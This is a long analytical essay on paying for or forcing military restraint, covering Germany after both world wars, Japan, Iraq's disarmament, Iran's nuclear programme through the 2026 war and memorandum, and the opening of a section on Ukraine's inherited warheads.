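The French economist Étienne Mantoux replied to Keynes in *The Carthaginian Peace* (1946). He calculated that between 1933 and 1939 Germany spent about seven times as much each year on rearmament as the reparations Keynes had called unpayable. The demands were also smaller than they looked, because the Allies set the bill at 132 billion gold marks in 1921 but put off 82 billion of it with little expectation of collecting it. Germany had paid roughly 20 billion when payments ended in the early 1930s, and for several years it borrowed more from abroad than it paid in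 reparations.

Mantoux's comparison shows that a determined government could raise the money at home, but not that it could have transferred it abroad. Hitler paid German workers and companies in marks, whereas reparations required foreign currency.

The timing also weakens the claim that reparations brought Hitler to power. The Nazis won less than 3 per cent of the vote in 1928, when Germany was paying regularly, and 37 per cent in July 1932, the month the creditors agreed to end reparations almost entirely. The Depression began between those elections. A defender of Keynes could reply that payments and short-term foreign loans had left Germany unusually exposed to the Depression, and that years of argument over reparations had discredited the politicians who tried to pay. This weaker version of his case seems reasonable.

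Others, including many in France at the time, argued that the terms were bearable and that the peace failed because the Allies stopped enforcing it. The military record gives this some support, since Germany gave up most of its weapons under threat and rearmed openly once the threats had lost their force. But the two explanations are connected, because terms are unlikely to last if the enforcing country's own voters think them excessive. British officials were reluctant to enforce a treaty that many of them considered unjust, and Keynes's book had helped to persuade the public that it was.

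Germany received benefits as well as punishment in the 1920s. In 1924 the Dawes Plan eased reparations and opened the way for American loans. Germany joined the League of Nations in 1926, and the last occupying troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years ahead of schedule. Koch and colleagues point out that the Allies never seriously tried to make signing the Locarno agreements conditional on German compliance. Germany therefore did not have to stop its secret work to get these benefits.

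### From the Morgenthau Plan to the Marshall Plan

In August 1944 the American treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, read a State Department plan for Germany and concluded that it would allow the country to start another war within about ten years. His alternative went much further than Versailles. The Allies would destroy the arms industry and split Germany into two states, with an international zone around the Ruhr. Within about six months they would remove or destroy every factory in that zone and wreck its mines. Versailles had left German expertise in place, but under Morgenthau's plan the Allies would also encourage the region's skilled workers to leave and disperse them as widely as possible.

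Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a shorter version at Quebec in September 1944, under which Germany would become "primarily agricultural and pastoral in its character". The American press revealed the plan within days, and Roosevelt soon disowned it. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, used it to tell Germans that surrender would bring only ruin. Roosevelt's son-in-law, an army officer, told Morgenthau that American troops thought the plan was worth thirty divisions to the enemy. That figure was rhetoric, and German soldiers had many other reasons to keep fighting. But the reasoning behind it matches Schelling's point about threats that offer no way out.

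Only parts of the plan became policy. Directive JCS 1067 barred American occupation forces from taking steps towards Germany's economic recovery, but War Department officials had inserted loopholes that commanders used to keep the mines open. In 1946 the occupying powers limited German steel production to about a quarter of its pre-war level. They also planned to cut heavy industry to half its 1938 level by closing 1,500 plants, and they banned Germany from building aircraft or merchant ships.

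Denial was expensive for the countries imposing it. Germany could not pay for food imports without exports, so the occupiers had to feed it. In the American zone, the daily ration was 1,550 calories over the first winter but fell to 1,180 by late May 1946. German industry had also supplied much of Europe, so shortages in Germany held back recovery elsewhere.

Former president Herbert Hoover visited Germany at President Truman's request and published several reports in early 1947. He called the idea of a pastoral Germany an illusion, because the land could not support the population unless the Allies killed or moved 25 million people. General Lucius Clay, who ran the American zone, feared that hungry Germans would turn to communism. In July 1947 a new directive, JCS 1779, replaced JCS 1067 and stated that a prosperous Europe needed "a stable and productive Germany".

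American policy changed because the old one cost too much and relations with the Soviet Union had broken down, not to reward German compliance. Denial continued after recovery began, and the Allies were still blowing up parts of the Blohm & Voss shipyard in Hamburg in 1949. That year Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, complained to them that it made no sense to encourage industry while removing factories.

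The United States announced the Marshall Plan, its programme of aid for European recovery, in June 1947 and later extended it to West Germany, largely as loans. In 1953 West Germany agreed to repay $1.1 billion of the American aid, and it made the last payment in 1971. A currency reform in 1948 also contributed to West Germany's later growth.

Marshall aid, the most famous example of buying peace, hardly induced West Germany to show restraint, because the country had no army when the aid arrived and foreign troops controlled it. If the aid affected German policy on weapons, it probably did so later, by giving West Germans a prosperous economy they would not want to risk.

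### Steel, soldiers and a renunciation

The bargains of the 1950s were closer to paid restraint. In 1947 some officials still hoped to separate the Ruhr from Germany, but in 1950 France proposed that several countries place their coal and steel under a shared authority. Six countries, including France and West Germany, founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951. In Tanner's volume, Dankward Gerhold writes that one purpose was to control German steel production, which had supplied the arms industry. France accepted the same rules for its steel. West Germany gave up some control over an industry essential to war and in return escaped restrictions that the Allies had imposed on it alone.

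The Korean War, which began in 1950, raised the question of whether to rearm Germany. In 1952 NATO set a target of 90 divisions, which Gerhold considers impossible without German manpower. France did not want an independent German army, so it proposed a European one. The resulting treaty would have banned nearly all arms production without permission and kept arms production out of most of Germany, including the Ruhr. The French parliament shelved the treaty in August 1954.

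Britain then proposed bringing West Germany into NATO and the Western European Union, a smaller defence pact. West Germany joined both in May 1955. Adenauer promised that it would not manufacture nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, nor long-range missiles, strategic bombers or large warships. Gerhold calls this promise the entrance fee to NATO. The promise did not cover buying or possessing such weapons, and West Germany gave up the option of acquiring nuclear weapons only when it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975.

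The new inspectorate, the Armaments Control Agency, had a staff of only 52 and carried out about 70 inspections a year across seven countries between 1968 and 1973. An agreement on its powers never took effect because France did not ratify it. Gerhold nevertheless thinks the system worked satisfactorily, because West Germany wanted to prove that it was complying. The 1920s commission carried out more inspections in a typical week than the agency did in a year, so the number of inspections is a poor guide to whether a country will comply.

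In the 1970s, the limits still cost West German shipyards export orders for warships that they could not legally build. But West Germany could ask for changes, and the Western European Union had already agreed to several. It dropped the naval limits in 1980 and the remaining limits on conventional arms production in 1984, but kept the controls on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. By then the victors wanted a stronger German army, so they had little reason to refuse.

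A country can easily comply with limits that others relax when they become burdensome. Finland's experience was similar. Its 1947 peace treaty restricted its forces, but the main signatories agreed to interpret the terms generously, for instance by allowing it to buy missiles. Finland observed the treaty until 1990, when its military commander said the limits had not significantly hampered his forces. Koch and colleagues find that governments are more likely to break agreements they were forced to accept. Finland's case suggests that it also matters how severe the terms are and whether they can change.

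### Testing the popular lesson

Germany's situation in 1945 differed from 1919 in many ways besides economic policy. In 1918 the German army had marched home in good order from a war fought mostly on other countries' land, and many Germans believed that politicians had betrayed it. In 1945 the defeat was undeniable because Allied armies occupied the whole country. The old government also ceased to exist, which fits the statistical finding that peace lasts longer when victors replace the loser's government. Germany was then divided, and its western half gained an American guarantee against a Soviet threat that made its former enemies useful allies. East Germany and Japan help to show which of these conditions recur.

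| | Germany after 1918 | West Germany after 1945 | East Germany after 1945 | Japan after 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Mainly the Rhineland | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Government | New republic, old officer corps | New, under Western supervision | New, under Soviet control | New constitution, emperor kept |
| Partition | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Economic treatment | Reparations, then easier terms and loans | Dismantling, then Marshall aid | Heavy reparations, no Marshall aid | Relief aid, no Marshall aid |
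| Foreign protector | None | United States | Soviet Union | United States |
| Later started a war | Yes | No | No | No |

Japan had 7.2 million men in its forces in 1945. Those on the mainland demobilised within months, and those overseas within a few years. The occupiers banned arms production and aircraft manufacture, and in November 1945 they destroyed Japan's cyclotrons, machines used for nuclear physics research. The constitution of 1947 renounced war and the maintenance of armed forces. In Tanner's volume, Takako Ueta notes that the peace treaty signed in 1951 contained neither limits on weapons nor inspections. By then the United States wanted to keep its own troops in Japan and was considering a Japanese army. A defeated country can therefore stay at peace without partition or treaty limits.

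East Germany's record is hard to reconcile with the idea that generosity kept the peace. East Germany started no war, even though the Soviet Union removed large amounts of its industrial equipment and kept it out of the Marshall Plan. The peaceful outcomes in the table match complete occupation and the presence of a protector's troops better than they match economic aid. But East Germany had little freedom to choose. Soviet tanks crushed an uprising there in 1953, and its restraint is better evidence of Soviet control than of what its people wanted.

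Aid may have mattered more in determining what kind of control the victors needed. West Germany had elections and a free press, and by the late 1950s a government that wanted to break its promises would have had to defend this to voters who were prospering under them. That probably helped a small inspectorate succeed. But the same voters had Soviet divisions across the border and American ones nearby, so the effect of their prosperity cannot be separated from the effect of their fear of losing protection.

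The comparison is more informative about removing capability than about paying for restraint. The limits of 1919 kept Germany weak while the Allies enforced them, but left it with the people and companies it needed to rearm. The treaty had no end date, but the Allies were willing to inspect for only about seven years. After 1945 the victors controlled the government as well as the factories, and they had their own continuing reason to stay.

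West Germany is not evidence that paying for restraint can replace removing capability, because the occupation came before the aid and foreign troops stayed after it ended. The closest test of benefits without that control came in the later 1920s, but the Allies attached few conditions and the Depression interrupted it. It is also unclear from West Germany and Japan whether restraint would outlast the support, since American troops are still in both countries.

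## Iraq and Iran: bombing, inspection and negotiated limits

The victors of 1945 could disarm Germany because their armies occupied it. The governments that wanted to disarm Iraq in the 1980s and 1990s, and Iran more recently, had no such control. They could bomb plants, send inspectors if the target's government would admit them, or offer something in return for limits. Iraq faced bombing and then inspection before the invasion of 2003. Iran has faced agreed limits, renewed sanctions and bombing within about ten years, so its record can be used to compare three policies towards one programme. The comparison is imperfect because each policy was applied to the programme as the previous one had left it.

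### Osirak and the programme that followed

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was helping Iraq build near Baghdad. Israel's leaders believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon in January 1991, when an American-led coalition went to war to drive it out of Kuwait. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, thanked the general who led Israel's air force in 1981 for making his job easier.

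The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes this account in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief. Osirak was under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, meaning that inspectors checked whether anyone was diverting material to weapons. She reports evidence that Iraq wanted the know-how it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor without safeguards, and did not plan to make plutonium for bombs at Osirak itself. In the longer article behind the brief, she concludes that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme but also forced it onto a slower technical route.

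That route was uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and bomb designers usually want about 90 per cent. Iraq relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so it lands in a separate collector. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then dropped it, because it took huge amounts of equipment and electricity to make very little product. Its advantage for Iraq was that local factories could make much of the equipment, so foreign governments had fewer shipments to notice or block.

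Within months of the raid, Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead the nuclear weapons work. The timing supports Braut-Hegghammer's argument. But Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, and a government in a long and destructive war might have turned to nuclear weapons without the raid.

According to a Belfer Center brief, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the 1991 war interrupted its program. But it was further from producing enough material for a bomb, because its enrichment machines had made little more than a kilogram of low-enriched uranium. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash project to build a single bomb from the highly enriched uranium fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its research reactors. Israel's 1981 raid had destroyed the Osirak reactor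 but left Iraq with the fuel.

Braut-Hegghammer expects the effect of a strike to depend on how advanced the programme is. A state with only a few research facilities may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find new suppliers. A state that has partly mastered the technology faces higher costs after a strike but also has a new reason to want a deterrent, so the strike could either discourage or encourage it. A state that can already make bomb material can rebuild fastest, and its officials and scientists have an interest in doing so. In 2011 she put Iran among these advanced states and warned that an attack could bring an Iranian bomb closer unless Iran was also given reasons not to build one.

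### The disarmament of Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 war, the UN Security Council combined denial with an inducement. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and any work on nuclear weapons. In return, the embargo on Iraqi oil, in force since August 1990, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

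The IAEA handled the nuclear work and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Iraq had to declare what it owned, and inspectors compared its declarations with what they found on site, foreign companies' sales records and photographs from American U-2 aircraft. They destroyed forbidden items or watched Iraqi workers do it, and they installed cameras and sensors in factories that could resume weapons work.

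Iraq's first declarations were false. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying electromagnetic separation equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. That September, Iraqi forces held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents on the nuclear weapons programme. Still, by February 1994 the IAEA had shipped the last highly enriched uranium out of the country, and UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of 48 missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk, so it admitted putting biological agents into weapons and handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. Inspectors demolished its main biological weapons plant the following year.

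After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, found that Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that it no longer had stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Yet the Iraqi government had acted for years as if it were hiding something.

Inspectors struggled to verify Iraq's disarmament partly because Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its forbidden weapons in the summer of 1991 and kept few records. Suppose suppliers' files show that Iraq bought parts for 100 warheads. Inspectors have destroyed 60, and officials claim that they blew up the other 40 in the desert years ago. The inspectors may find fragments, but they cannot tell whether these came from 40 warheads or 25, and they cannot rely on the word of officials who have lied about the whole programme.

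Saddam also had reasons to keep others uncertain about his weapons. After his capture he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond if he kept inspectors out. Inspection also threatened his personal safety, because UNSCOM wanted access to the palaces and to the guard units that had helped to hide weapons and also protected him. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq therefore faced Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security in practice, even though it had little left to hide.

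The promised reward also became doubtful. President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want the sanctions lifted while Saddam held power. In 1997 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the argument that the sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in 1998 Congress passed a law supporting the removal of Saddam's government. Iraq faced an acute form of the assurance dilemma because it could expect the sanctions to continue whatever it did.

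Iraq repeatedly stopped cooperating with inspectors during 1998. They left in December, and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Nobody inspected Iraq for almost four years, so foreign intelligence agencies relied heavily on old gaps in Iraq's accounts of its weapons programmes. Inspectors returned in November 2002 under threat of invasion. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and the invasion began less than two weeks later.

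Judged by remaining capability, Iraq is probably the strongest case for denial without occupation. Inspections and the embargo both contributed, the embargo by keeping Iraq short of money and parts. Iraq's restraint might not have outlasted the sanctions, because the Survey Group concluded that Saddam meant to rebuild some of his weapons capability once sanctions ended, although it found no written plan. Disarmament did not end the conflict, because American leaders also wanted a different government in Baghdad and outsiders could not confirm after 1998 that the weapons were gone.

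### Iran under the 2015 agreement

By 2015 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. That July it reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which took effect in January 2016. Iran accepted these main limits:

- It would not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power-plant fuel, for 15 years.
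- For the same 15 years it would keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process, which contains 203 kg of uranium.
- It would enrich with only 5,060 basic centrifuges at Natanz for ten years, and would not enrich at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, for 15 years.
- It would remove the core of its reactor at Arak and redesign it to produce much less plutonium.

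Iran agreed to reduce its own capability, shipping about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and putting roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily, monitor centrifuge workshops for 20 years and track uranium from the mills for 25 years. They could also ask to see places that Iran had not declared.

In return, the UN and the European Union lifted most nuclear sanctions, and the United States stopped penalising foreign companies for buying Iranian oil or dealing with many Iranian banks. Iran regained access to tens of billions of dollars in frozen assets. But other American sanctions remained, and many foreign banks avoided business with Iran for fear of breaking them. Iranian officials complained that they were getting less than the agreement had promised.

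By a rough calculation, the stockpile limit kept Iran well short of the low-enriched uranium it would have needed for a bomb. The IAEA's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Making that much would take about 840 kg of 3.67 per cent uranium, four times what the agreement allowed, assuming the waste was about as rich as natural uranium. Iran would therefore have had to enrich natural uranium as well, and 5,060 basic centrifuges would have taken about a year. American officials had put the time needed before the agreement at two or three months.

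The IAEA regularly reported that Iran was within the agreement's enrichment and stockpile limits up to the American withdrawal in May 2018. In 2016 Iran twice slightly exceeded its 130-tonne limit on heavy water, and each time it corrected this by shipping some abroad.

These findings left some questions about Iran's past open. In April 2018 Israel displayed a captured archive of Iranian nuclear weapons research, most of it from before the end of 2003. Inspectors later found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. In June 2025 the IAEA's board ruled that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over such material, according to the Iranian outlet Tabnak's Persian version of a later IAEA report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). By keeping the archive, Iran preserved some ability to build a weapon later.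 This is a reason to doubt that it had given up the nuclear option for good, but it does not show that Iran was making bomb material while the agreement was in force.

### Growth after the American withdrawal

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored the sanctions in two stages that year. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Iran stayed within the enrichment and stockpile limits for another year while Britain, France and Germany tried to preserve some trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300 kg stockpile limit and began enriching to about 4.5 per cent. It reached 20 per cent in January 2021 and stopped giving inspectors the additional access the following month. In April 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent, days after an explosion at Natanz that Iran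 blamed on Israel.

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The 60 per cent stock is more worrying because most of the work of enrichment comes at the start. Getting from natural uranium to 3.67 per cent takes more than two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, and getting to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of it. By the IAEA's measure, the 440.9 kg contained enough uranium-235 for about ten bombs.

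Renewed sanctions cut Iran's oil income sharply but did not stop this growth. The growth came after the United States ended sanctions relief, though sabotage and the killing of an Iranian nuclear scientist in November 2020 probably contributed too. Iran may also have been seeking better terms for a new deal, as Volpe's account of nuclear bargaining would predict. Talks in 2021 and 2022 came close to restoring the original deal. Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under the next president, which the Biden administration had no power to give. It also wanted the IAEA to drop its questions about the undeclared uranium.

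### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

The United States and Iran were negotiating again when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. Israeli strikes continued until 24 June, and American aircraft and missiles hit three nuclear sites on 22 June. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working at the time.

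The IAEA stopped inspections in Iran when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, and the Iranian foreign minister agreed on procedures for new inspections, but Iran cancelled them on 20 November, the day the agency's board called for detailed reports on Iran's uranium. By then Britain, France and Germany had triggered the return of UN sanctions.

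In February 2026, according to Tabnak, satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. Iran refused a request to inspect the site. Grossi attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva that month. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck targets in the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. The new bombing hit several nuclear sites, and a strike on 29 March severely damaged a heavy water plant at Khondab. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April.

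American officials gave several reasons for the war, but Trump's main one was to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Some American intelligence did little to support that reason. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) quotes written testimony by Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability after June 2025. Both attacks came while Iran was negotiating, which made any future offer less credible to Iran.

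### The June 2026 memorandum

On 17 June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-paragraph memorandum. Analysts cited in *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* (Hussain, 2026) said it returned to the familiar exchange of nuclear limits for sanctions relief and oil sales. It offered Iran much larger benefits than in 2015. The United States agreed to end its naval blockade within 30 days, issue waivers for Iranian oil exports immediately and make frozen funds available. A final deal was to end all sanctions and include a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion.

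The nuclear terms were much less detailed. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to settle the future of its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. The terms left the method, the timing and the question of further enrichment to a final deal within 60 days. Until then Iran would "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program", which meant that inspectors would still have no access to the bombed plants.

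The order of the steps also matters. Under the text published in *Iran live updates* (Brennan, El-Bawab and Shalvey, 2026) from an American official's reading, talks on nuclear limits would begin only once both sides had started to carry out the paragraphs on the ceasefire, the blockade, shipping, oil waivers and frozen funds. The early benefits were therefore payment for a ceasefire and open shipping, and payment for nuclear restraint was to come later.

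The two governments also seem to have understood the payments differently. The memorandum promised to make the frozen funds "fully available for use" upon implementation. But *US, Iran signed deal to end war, reopen Strait of Hormuz* (Turan, 2026) quotes an American official who said Washington would release some of the money in phases tied to "verifiable milestones". Another official said none had been released yet.

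WTOP News' *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (2026) traces the deal's collapse to its paragraph on the Strait of Hormuz, under which Iran would "make arrangements" for safe passage and charge nothing for 60 days. Iran took this to mean it could direct traffic and perhaps charge tolls afterwards. The United States disagreed and set up another route along Oman's coast. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), about two weeks after the deal was announced the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two vessels and retaliated. Negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July.

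After attacks on three more ships, American forces struck over 80 targets, and on 7 July the Treasury revoked the oil waiver, which was due to run until 21 August. Mint's *Trump calls Iran govt 'cancer'* reports that Iran could complete sales it had already agreed, but the money would go into a blocked account. This is close to the recoverable payment that Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggested, but it did not keep the peace. On 8 July Trump said the memorandum was over. Iran's foreign ministry replied that the strikes and the loss of the oil waiver had made parts of the truce "ineffective", according to ARY News' *Donald Trump tells NATO deal with Iran is 'over'* (2026). The United States then restored the blockade.

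Control of the strait may have been worth more to Iran than the toll revenue alone suggests. The Indian Express' *US-Iran MoU* (2026) cites estimates of more than $11 billion to $13 billion a year from tolls, compared with about $60 billion from oil and fuel sales. But Iran could charge tolls for as long as it controlled the strait, whereas the US president who granted an oil waiver, or a successor, could quickly revoke it.

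Opposition at home also made the offer harder to accept. Hardliners chanted death threats against the Iranian negotiators, and some Revolutionary Guards officers considered any return of inspectors to the damaged sites an unacceptable concession (Turani, 2026, *Tehran's familiar battle lines return over deal with US*). But the deal's collapse is weak evidence about whether money can buy nuclear restraint from Iran, because the deal failed before the two sides had agreed what restraint the money would buy.

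### Destroyed plants and missing uranium

| | 2015 agreement (from January 2016) | Renewed sanctions (May 2018 to June 2025) | Force (since June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 4.5% in 2019, 20% and then 60% in 2021 | No enrichment confirmed |
| Enriched uranium | Under 300 kg as hexafluoride | 440.9 kg at 60%, 8,599.6 kg at lower levels | Location and condition unknown |
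| Enrichment plants | Natanz only, with 5,060 basic centrifuges | Three known plants working | Those three destroyed or badly damaged, one more never inspected |
| Inspection | Daily access to enrichment plants, wide access elsewhere | Near-daily visits, but less access from 2021 | Bushehr power plant only |
| Economic terms | Broad sanctions relief | Relief withdrawn | Sanctions and blockade, with an oil waiver for three weeks |

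The case for force is strongest in the table's row on plants. The 2015 agreement left Iran with a working enrichment industry, and its limits on centrifuges would have begun to ease in early 2026. After the strikes, Iran had no enrichment plant that outsiders knew to be working. On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that since June 2025 the IAEA had seen no work to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities. Many critics of bombing would have expected visible repairs within those sixteen months.

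However, the IAEA was judging mainly from satellite images, which can show cranes over a wrecked hall at Natanz but would probably miss a small workshop in a tunnel. Because Iran's uranium is already enriched to 60 per cent, a small plant could finish the enrichment. On common estimates of their output, fewer than 200 of Iran's more advanced centrifuges could bring enough of it to 90 per cent for one bomb in about a month. Iran would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working weapon, which would take longer.

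A new enrichment plant at Isfahan is especially important. Iran told the IAEA about it in 2025 but never let inspectors see it, and they do not know whether it contains centrifuges or is an empty hall. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the agency's growing concern about the plant, expressed in a confidential report of 13 November.

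The uranium may be buried under the bombed sites, in which case the strikes have at least made it harder to reach. Grossi wrote in the November report that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. This reflects missing information and does not mean that Iran has moved the uranium or is building a bomb. The agreement and the strikes failed in different ways. Under the agreement, Iran could have enriched a known stock at a known plant, and inspectors would probably have noticed within days. Since the strikes, Iran has had much less equipment, but outsiders might not notice what it does with what remains.

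The use of force is only partly to blame for the missing 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, because Iran produced it after the United States left the agreement. If the agreement had survived, an attack in 2025 would have left less than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium unaccounted for, which is too little for a bomb. The agreement also made bombing easier to consider by keeping the programme at a few known sites.

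Iran says that the attacks prevent inspection. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued that the IAEA could not demand access while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Iranian officials also accuse the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action. In November the State Department offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, and Iran replied that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy. The four Western powers on the IAEA's board answered that no technical obstacle prevents a visit and accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran's refusal of access is consistent with both sincere fear and an attempt to hide uranium.

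That autumn, inspectors could visit only facilities at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Grossi meanwhile encouraged Iran to accept gradual steps towards normal inspection.

Iran's lack of rebuilding does not prove that it has stopped nuclear work. After the 1981 bombing of Osirak, Iraq did its most important work at new sites and with a different technology, and inspectors who visited its declared facilities missed it for ten years. Iran may be doing something similar, or it may have decided that rebuilding would only lead to more bombing, or it may lack the money and equipment to start. How long the restraint will last depends heavily on which explanation is correct, and only inspectors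 could determine that with any confidence.

### Failed offers and stopped payments

From 2016 to 2018, the IAEA found Iran within the enrichment and stockpile limits, and the United States withdrew sanctions relief anyway. Iran is therefore poor evidence for the claim, often made about it, that rewards cannot secure restraint. Iraq in the 1990s is a more mixed case. It hid weapons programmes for the first four years, while it was still formally offered an end to sanctions, but American leaders had also said that full disarmament might not be enough to end them.

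The talks of 2021 and 2022 look more like a failure of inducement, since Iran turned down terms close to those it had accepted in 2015. But the American withdrawal in 2018 had already made any American promise worth less. In the earlier bargaining example, even a small risk that payments would end made full dismantlement too expensive to buy, and Iran had reason to think the risk was large.

The 2018 withdrawal still counts against the policy. A 15-year agreement that began in 2016 had to survive four American presidential elections. If each carried a one in four chance of producing a president who would leave, the agreement had a 32 per cent chance of lasting its full term. Congress never approved it as a treaty, so a president could leave it easily. Anyone who proposes paying for restraint over decades has to explain why the payments would continue, and the negotiators of 2015 had no good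 explanation.

Denial by force has also required repeated military action. The United States and Israel attacked again eight months after their first attack, and the American blockade had turned back at least 163 vessels by early December 2026, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. On 4 December Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government, while Iran's top security official said its seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. Neither side was then offering a nuclear deal. Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, and an Iranian spokesman said Tehran would not discuss its nuclear programme until the war and the blockade had ended, according to India TV News' *Trump rules out deal with Iran*.

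## Ukraine, North Korea and Libya: payment for giving up weapons

Under the 2015 agreement, Iran kept its enrichment industry but limited it in return for benefits. Three earlier bargains also exchanged benefits for nuclear restraint, but the countries gave up very different things. Ukraine sent away every nuclear warhead on its territory in the 1990s, and Libya handed over its enrichment equipment in 2004. North Korea shut down its plutonium plants in 1994 without dismantling them, and restarted them eight years later. All three could later say that other governments had broken their promises, so their histories help show whether restraint survives when a bargain goes wrong.

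### The weapons Ukraine inherited

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. In *The Trilateral Process* (2011), Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations, counts 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers to carry them. Ukraine also had some 2,500 shorter-range warheads, which had gone to Russia by May 1992.

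Ukraine could not have fired the missiles by itself. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, gave the launch codes to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin. Ukrainian troops looked after the missiles day to day, but both governments said that a launch needed orders from Russian headquarters as well as from Ukraine's president, so Ukraine had something like a veto. Both governments had reasons to describe the arrangement this way, since Russia wanted to look in charge and Ukraine wanted to look responsible.

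Holding the weapons still gave Ukraine options. With time, its engineers might have replaced the launch controls, or used the uranium in the warheads to make new warheads. Soon after independence, senior missile officers spent a day explaining to foreign and defence ministry officials what an independent force would involve. The warheads would last only 10 to 15 years and needed delicate handling. Ukraine had no test site and no supply of tritium, a gas that increases a warhead's power but decays over time. Its factories had built some of the missiles, but it depended on Russia to maintain the others. An independent force would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions.

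The officials also doubted that nuclear weapons would help against political pressure from Moscow, and expected them to damage relations with the West. The government kept the review quiet, perhaps because publicity would have weakened its bargaining position. Ukraine was therefore being paid to give up the chance to become a nuclear power, which was worth much less than a working arsenal. As in the earlier bargaining example, the high cost of building weapons made it affordable to pay for restraint.

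### Fuel for warheads

Ukraine declared in 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, that it would have no nuclear weapons. Its parliament later became less willing to give them up, and in July 1993 it voted 226 to 15 to claim ownership of them. The government wanted protection for its borders, payment for the uranium, help with the cost of dismantling the weapons, and a say in how the work was done. It reached a deal with Russia that September, but the deal collapsed almost immediately, amid complaints in Kyiv that President Leonid Kravchuk had given up too much for too little.

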